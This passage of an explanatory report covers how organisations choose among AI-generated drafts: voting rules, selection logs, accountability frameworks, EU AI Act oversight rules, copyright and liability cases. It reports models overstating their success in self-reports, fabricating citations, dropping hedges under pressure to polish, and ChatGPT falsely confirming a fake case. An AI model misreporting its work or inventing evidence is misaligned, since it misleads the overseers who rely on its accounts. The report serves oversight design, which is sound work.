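The system doesn't check facts either. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that tenants had 30 days to ask for a review, they could unanimously endorse a letter that gave that deadline.

### Letting minorities strike out drafts

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. In the paper's example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The insult wins because the Schulze method ignores how many copies an option has. Tessler and colleagues measured extra weight for minorities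 only on average, which doesn't protect any particular group.

Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, which lets each group of voters block a share of the possible statements equal to its share of the voters. For example, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it.

When the list of drafts is fixed, a simple procedure lets a minority block some of them. If seven reviewers have eight drafts of a letter, each reviewer in turn strikes out the remaining draft they think is worst, and the last one left wins. Suppose two reviewers strongly object to any letter that leaves out the right to a review. If only two drafts leave it out, the objectors can make sure that neither wins. If six drafts leave it out, the objectors can't strike them all, and the other five reviewers may remove the two drafts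 that include it.

So a minority's protection depends on what the model tends to write. Chooi and colleagues accept this and say that the group must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. Their experiments used preferences simulated by ChatGPT, so they don't show how real groups would use their vetoes.

### Generative social choice

A group that doesn't need a single text can choose a set in which different statements represent different people. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) developed a method for this. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people.

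The method first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people all rate as highly as possible, which means maximising the 20th-highest rating. It adds that statement to the set, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the process with the remaining 80. A language model writes the statements and predicts how people would rate them.

The method guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If 20 or more people would all rate some statement at or above a given level, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate at or above that level. This holds for any statement anyone could write, including those the model never produced. But the guarantee is limited, because everyone else in the group may be assigned statements they rate below that level.

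The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best statement for a group. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale and put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order. The model was also bad at finding people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering program for that step.

The researchers tried the method on abortion policy, using the opinions of 100 people in the United States to write five statements. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then matched each person to one of them. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when GPT-4o wrote five statements from the same opinions in one attempt. Both numbers are inflated because the researchers chose the matching that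 gave the highest average rating.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title as the original paper, shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be off by one point, a group may lose up to two points before the guarantee protects it. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the possible supporters, a group must be 25% larger to have a claim. The sequel also limits the total length of the set and divides the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite view, the first view gets nine tenths of the words.

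Their system, PROSE, beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city. GPT-4o also judged this comparison, through a different prompt, and no users rated the results. By GPT-4o's ratings, between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements the researchers sampled would still have given some group a valid complaint.

Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants could vote on one another's statements alongside the generated set, and adopt the set only if none of those statements reveals an unrepresented group. In the housing office, the tenants' adviser could add her own letter to the final vote.

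### What happens to three people with a strong objection

Ten reviewers have to choose between draft A, which leaves out the right to a review, and draft B, which includes it. Seven score A at 8 out of 10 and B at 7. The other three score A at 0 and B at 8.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins by seven votes to three |
| One preference model fitted to everyone's comparisons | A wins, because it wins 70% of comparisons |
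| Average score | B wins, with 7.3 against 5.6 |
| Highest minimum score | B wins, with 7 against 0 |
| Proportional veto, with eight drafts of which two leave out the right | neither of those two drafts can win |
| Proportional set of four letters | B gets a place in the set, but so does A |

A majority vote ignores how strongly the three object. Averaging takes this into account, but it changes the result only if there are enough objectors. With one objector instead of three, A wins by 7.2 to 7.1. Averaging also rewards exaggeration and assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way, which reviewers often don't. Choosing the option with the highest minimum score protects even a single objector, but it lets one person block almost anything by scoring it zero.

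*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such rules as expressions of different moral priorities, so accuracy alone can't settle which is right. For the housing letter, a proportional rule seems best suited to the early rounds. The system can breed from several drafts at once, so the adviser's preferred draft could have descendants even if most reviewers liked another one better. None of these studies tested a proportional rule for choosing parents. In the last round the office needs one letter, and a proportional veto would give the three objectors more protection than a majority vote.

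As with a single reviewer, a program or a person should reject drafts that omit legally required information before anyone votes.

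## Who answers for a document produced this way, and what must be recorded?

The organisation that sends a document is normally responsible for it to the people who rely on it, however the text was produced. If a housing office's letter gives the wrong deadline and a tenant loses her chance of a review, she will complain to the office. The office cannot reasonably reply that a model wrote the sentence and the housing officer only picked it.

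Responsibility is harder to assign within the office. The officer picked the letter, but a colleague may have written the rule that selected her shortlist, and her manager may have allowed her ten minutes for the whole job. To establish who did what, the office needs a record made while the letter was being produced.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. Most of the studies that define accountability describe a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. For the officer, the forum could be her manager, an ombudsman or a court, and any of them would want to know what "a human chose this letter" means.

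### What a click establishes

That sentence could support four claims: that the officer caused this letter to go out, that she understood it, that she checked it, or that she accepted responsibility for it.

| Claim | Good evidence for it | Does a click on a draft establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| She caused the result | the other drafts she could have picked | partly |
| She understood the letter | her own explanation of what tenants must do | no |
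| She checked it | a comparison of each date with the rule | no |
| She accepted responsibility | an explicit approval by someone with the authority to give it | no |

Even the first claim needs more evidence than the click. If the other seven drafts were nearly identical to the one she picked, her choice changed almost nothing. And if she picked draft 5 in the first round for its opening, that choice explains little about a deadline the model added in the fourth round.

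None of the other three claims implies the rest. A colleague can compare two dates with the rule without understanding how the office calculates rent, and a head of department can sign a letter without reading it. If the office labelled the button "I approve this letter for sending", a click by someone with the right authority would establish the fourth claim, but it wouldn't show that she had checked anything.

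### What to put in a selection log

A selection log is a record of what the system generated, what it showed, what the reviewer chose, and why. It should start with the model and prompt versions, but those aren't enough to reconstruct a run. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) points out that the same prompt may not produce the same output twice. The office therefore has to store the drafts themselves, including the ones nobody read. A thousand one-page letters take up only about 1.5 megabytes, less than many phone photos.

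The log must also record the rule that formed the shortlist. Without it, nobody can find out whether the officer rejected the drafts that mentioned the right to a review or never saw them. For a similar reason, the log should include the order of the drafts on the screen and any score or ranking shown beside them. DOCUEVAL, a tool for evaluating documents, makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they see the model's. Timestamps in the log would show whether the officer did the same. The tool's designers demonstrated it on one simulated peer review, so they have no evidence yet that making reviewers assess first improves their judgement.

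The officer should record her reasons when she makes the choice, because a reason she gives after a complaint may be a reconstruction. One line is enough for the draft she chooses. She needs to explain a rejection only when she found a fault in the draft, since if she had to write eight explanations per round, she would soon fall back on stock phrases like "less clear". She should record injections and hand edits word for word.

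A ticked box is weak evidence that someone checked a fact. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for writing scientific papers that keeps a separate record for every claim in the text. Each record contains the exact claim, its approval status, a link to the evidence, the approver's role and the time. A scientific paper may need hundreds of these records, but the housing letter makes only a few factual claims.

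Here is an invented entry for the last round, in the version of the example where the model writes 200 drafts and a program shows eight:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Income-reporting letter, round 5 of 5, 3 March, 10:42 to 11:05 |
| Model and prompt | model version 4.1, prompt version 3, parent: draft 31 of round 4 |
| Candidates | 200, all stored |
| Shortlist rule | dropped 61 drafts lacking "1 April", "30 days" or "14 days", then drew eight of the other 139 at random |
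| Display | drafts 112, 17, 164, 9, 88, 141, 53, 190, in that order, no scores shown |
| Injection | "Keep the paragraph about reviews, but shorten it" (A. Lind, before the round) |
| Choice | draft 88 (A. Lind, housing officer): "Says what to do first. Review paragraph is short." |
| Rejected for a fault | draft 17: "Sounds as if reporting is optional" |
| Factual check | J. Moreau, who had not seen the drafts, against the text of the rule: the two deadlines are swapped |
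| Edit | A. Lind, by hand: corrected both deadlines |
| Second check | J. Moreau: start date, both deadlines and back rent all match the rule |
| Approval | R. Haas, head of rent services, 4 March, 09:15, for the exact text stored as version 88b |

Draft 88 passed the program's check because it contained all three phrases, and the officer liked it. If the log had recorded only her click, it would have shown a successful choice, even though both deadlines in the letter were wrong.

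Recorded times are useful too. Eight one-page letters take about eight minutes to read, so if an entry lasted forty seconds, she can't have read them all. The 23 minutes above don't prove that she did, since she may have left the page open while doing something else.

Chaturvedi and colleagues note that full logs are sensitive data. The office should keep tenants' names out of the log and decide in advance who may see the officer's timings. If her manager uses them to rank the staff, people will learn to leave the page open so that they seem to have spent longer reading.

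### Why a model's account of its changes isn't enough

The quickest way to record what changed between two drafts is to ask the model. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested how reliably a model reports on its own proposals during an evolutionary search. They ran the search on Contexto, a word game that ranks every guess by how close its meaning is to a hidden target, which has rank 1. Even failed guesses, which most experiments never score, therefore get an exact grade.

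With each proposal, the model stated the probability that it would reach the top 100 and gave a reason for it. Across 200 runs, some of which had reporting switched off, the researchers collected 12,249 reports. All three models in the evolutionary search were far too confident:

| Model | Average stated chance of reaching the top 100 | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
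| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

In one case the target was "fever". The model gave its proposal an 80% chance, and the best word in it ranked 5,053rd.

Higher stated probabilities tended to go with better guesses. This was clearest for Gemma, although its probabilities were the furthest from the truth. A model's confidence could therefore help an office decide which drafts to check first, but it is a bad reason to skip a check.

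The reasons had even less effect. The model wrote each reason after the words it was supposed to explain, so the reason can't have produced them. It could have influenced the next mutation, because the search included it in the prompt for that mutation. To test this, Pan and colleagues replayed 754 mutations with the original reason, an unrelated one, filler text or nothing in its place. The original reason brought no measurable benefit. The results rule out an improvement of more than about 250 ranks, in a game where guesses ranked as low as 79,552nd.

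Selection didn't make the reports more accurate either. The proposals that survived came with no better reports than those that died out, and accuracy didn't pass from parents to offspring, as one would expect when the fitness function scores only the guess. In the housing search, likewise, the officer picks the letter she likes and nobody scores the note that came with it.

The study covers one word game and three fairly small models, whose reports were forecasts and reasons, not summaries of edits. A stronger model may describe its edits quite well, since it can read both versions. The office doesn't have to find out whether it does, because ordinary comparison software lists every changed word. Suppose the model's note reads "made the paragraph about reviews friendlier", and the comparison shows that "within 14 days" has become "within a few weeks". The note is accurate but doesn't mention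 that the tenant has lost her deadline. The office can keep such notes in the log if it labels them as the model's and stores the comparison next to them.

### Advice from a model, approval from a person

Under *Paper Pilot*, a model may flag gaps, check citations and recommend revisions. Only the manuscript owner, the person accountable for the paper, may decide whether the science is valid, the methods are adequate and the evidence is sufficient, and whether to release the paper. Jha and colleagues argue that if one model writes a claim and another approves it, the paper can look reviewed even though no accountable person has judged it.

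The owner must give approval at eight gates, which cover the scope, the literature, the method, the evidence, the claims, any advice from a model reviewer, each section and the final release. Each gate has conditions that stop the work, such as a number that nobody can trace to its source. Under this scheme, an LLM judge in the housing office could rank or reject drafts, but its verdict could never fill the approval field.

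Jha and colleagues tested Paper Pilot's rules for the writing model but not its human gates. In their main test, two OpenAI models had to write a literature section on six topics using four real papers. The papers did not cover two of the topics, but the instructions required a citation for every topic. Without the rules, gpt-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. The weaker gpt-4o-mini fabricated none, but wrote confidently about the unsupported topics without citations. Neither model noted that evidence was missing. With the rules, neither fabricated any citations, and in 88 of 90 cases they marked the unsupported topic as missing evidence.

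The rules worked less well under pressure. When a follow-up message said that the editor would not accept gaps, gpt-4o-mini filled them on 72% of the unsupported topics and gpt-5.2 on 8%. An office could easily create the same pressure by telling the model that every letter must have a complete set of dates.

In another test, Jha and colleagues gave the models cautious paragraphs and asked for more polished and compelling versions. Without the rules, all 45 revisions added an unsupported number, added a superlative or removed a hedge. With the rules, about 60% still did. The paragraphs and their data were artificial, and the researchers call the result preliminary. It is still a good reason to check an approved letter again after a model has polished it.

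The tests had no human approvers, so they don't show whether a person at a gate would catch the model's errors. They also didn't measure how much work eight gates would create.

The Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF), which Chaturvedi and colleagues assembled from their review, spreads responsibility more widely. The right-hand column shows how it applies to the housing office.

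| Layer | Who answers for it | What this covers in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model and provenance | the model's provider, and anyone who trained it further | the model's identity, version and known risks |
| Application logic and guardrails | the developer and the organisation using the system | the shortlist rule and the date check |
| Human oversight and review | the organisation and the professional who reviews | picks, refusals and corrections |
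| Governance, audit and redress | the organisation | audits, complaints, and help for a tenant who missed a deadline |

Every override and sign-off should be traceable to a named person. The table makes it harder to blame the officer for everything, since she personally answers for only part of one row. The office has the least control over the first row because it can't order the provider to fix the model. It can only choose another model or rely on its contract and the law.

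Nobody has tested LAAF in use, and Chaturvedi and colleagues do not claim that it works. Their review found few studies that measured whether human oversight stops harmful outputs. The framework also assumes that a person reviews a single output before anyone acts on it. In a search, the reviewer sees only a few of the many outputs, so the office should name someone responsible for the shortlist rule as well as for the final letter.

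### The EU's rules on oversight

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with people who review a system's output, but only one applies as of December 2026.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

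Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. A system that decides whether a tenant keeps her subsidy would probably count as high-risk, while one that only helps to word a letter about a rule that applies to everyone probably would not.

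These duties don't apply yet. LAAF dates them from 2 August 2026, which was the original schedule. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and deferred many of the high-risk obligations, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for the products in Annex I, to 2 August 2028.

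Once Article 14 applies, choosing among drafts would satisfy only a small part of it. If the interface makes a reviewer pick one of eight drafts, with no way to reject them all or stop the run, she can't disregard the system. But the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### The EU's rule on published text

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced or altered it. It need not do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

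The European Commission (2026) explains both conditions in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*. It approved the guidelines in draft on 20 July 2026, to take effect on formal adoption once the translations were ready. Their web page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the other languages. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

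Under the guidelines, text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Private professional correspondence and internal documents don't count. If the housing office were in the EU, a letter to one tenant about her own rent would fall outside the rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the same letter sent to every subsidised household, because the readers are numerous but the office knows who they are. If the office also put the text on its website, the rule would almost certainly apply, since the Commission lists public administration and services among matters of public interest.

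The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. This requires at least fact-checking; spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval are not enough. The guidelines don't discuss choosing among drafts, but choosing alone seems unlikely to meet this definition. An officer who picks the friendliest of forty letters has not examined the facts, while a colleague who checks the final letter against the rule has, even if he never saw another draft.

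In one of the Commission's examples, public safety warnings qualify for the exception if an official approves them before they go out, under the responsibility of the relevant agency. In another, articles that a second AI system has reviewed and edited don't qualify if the human editor only glances at the grammar. So neither a phrase check nor an LLM judge can replace the human reviewer, though either could help.

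If a model makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exception no longer holds, and someone must review the text again or label it. The log entry above therefore ties the approval to one exact version. The public must also be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility. The office can publish a role, such as "head of rent services", with contact details instead of the officer's name.

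Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Because the rule is about disclosure, an office that skips the review can still publish legally with a label, but the label doesn't prevent errors such as a wrong deadline in a letter.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on the subject, published on 10 June 2026. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to making sure someone holds editorial responsibility. The code adds no duties to those in the Act, but the Commission has assessed it as adequate, so signing it is a simple way to demonstrate compliance. By 18 November,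 the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories had 219 names for the part on labelling, including the European Court of Auditors and the Barcelona Provincial Council.

### Copyright is a different question

Under US copyright law, picking the winning draft usually doesn't make someone its author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. It compared revising and resubmitting a prompt to rolling the dice again. It also rejected the argument that a person becomes the author of an output by adopting it.

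On this view, the officer's five picks give her no copyright in the letter. Sentences she wrote herself can be protected if they remain recognisable in the output, and so can her edits if they are creative enough. A creative selection and arrangement of several outputs, such as an anthology, can also qualify, but the protection covers the arrangement, not the generated texts.

The Office had already applied this approach to a long series of choices. In 2023 it refused to register Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* because he would not disclaim the parts that the image generator Midjourney had made. Allen, who said he had entered at least 624 prompts, sued the Office in 2024.

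In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The appeals court didn't decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture by itself.

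Copyright authorship matters very little for the housing letter, since it concerns who created the wording and can stop others from copying it, and nobody is likely to steal this letter. Liability is a separate question of who must answer for the harm a document does. A tenant can still lose her review because of a letter that has no author under the Copyright Office's rules, and the housing office can't avoid her claim by pointing out that nobody owns the text.

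### A signature without a check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a federal court in New York, a passenger sued the airline over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz couldn't practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca did not read the decisions it cited.

When doubts arose, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. The two lawyers kept defending the citations after the airline and the court questioned them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges named on the invented opinions.

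Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help. But the court's rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. LoDuca accepted responsibility for the brief by signing it, and he did not check it. The court held him to account for that, even though he had neither written the false passages nor chosen them from a list. The penalty might well have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted the mistake at once, since Castel's finding of bad faith rested largely on what they did afterwards.

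Courts have unusually clear rules about what a signature promises. An employee in a housing office who clicks on a draft hasn't made that promise, and any claim would usually be against her employer. The case still shows that a model's assurance is a weak defence.

### Blame without control

LoDuca could have looked up the cases, but other signers have no realistic chance of finding the error, and a rule that always blames the signer is unfair to them. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched off, and pilots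 who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude abruptly had to take control and then received much of the blame.

The housing officer could end up in the same position. Suppose a program shows her eight drafts with the same wrong deadline and no way to reject them all, and she has ten minutes to review five rounds of drafts that take forty minutes to read. Recording her approval would then mainly protect her manager from blame.

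In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by making it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. Green wants agencies to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to open that case to public scrutiny. The evidence on automation bias gives considerable support to his claim that people mostly can't do this oversight, though less so for experts on familiar tasks.

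Defenders of named approval can reply that accountability can still fail when no one is named. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat diffuse responsibility as a central way in which it fails, because when everyone had a small part in a decision, nobody has to explain it. A named approver at least has a reason to refuse a bad letter. This reply is more an argument than a finding, and it works only if the approver has the time to read the letter, the information to check it and the power to refuse it.

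The selection log can show whether those conditions held if it records how many minutes the officer had per letter, whether she had the rule in front of her, and what happened the last time she rejected a whole shortlist. If she has approved 300 letters in a row, either the letters are very good or her refusals don't count, and planting a few faulty drafts would help show which. Recording her workload could clear her of blame, whereas the manager who gave her ten minutes could use a log with only her name and a time to protect himself or herself.

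Green's demand for evidence in advance is also easier to meet for a letter than for many government algorithms. Before the office relies on anyone's approval, it can test that person on the same planted drafts under the normal time limit. If the person approves most of them, the office should change the reviewing job before it names anyone as responsible. The job may not need the full forty minutes, since one person can compare the final letter with the rule in perhaps five. The log can then record that this person checked the dates, without implying that anyone reviewed the other thirty-nine drafts.
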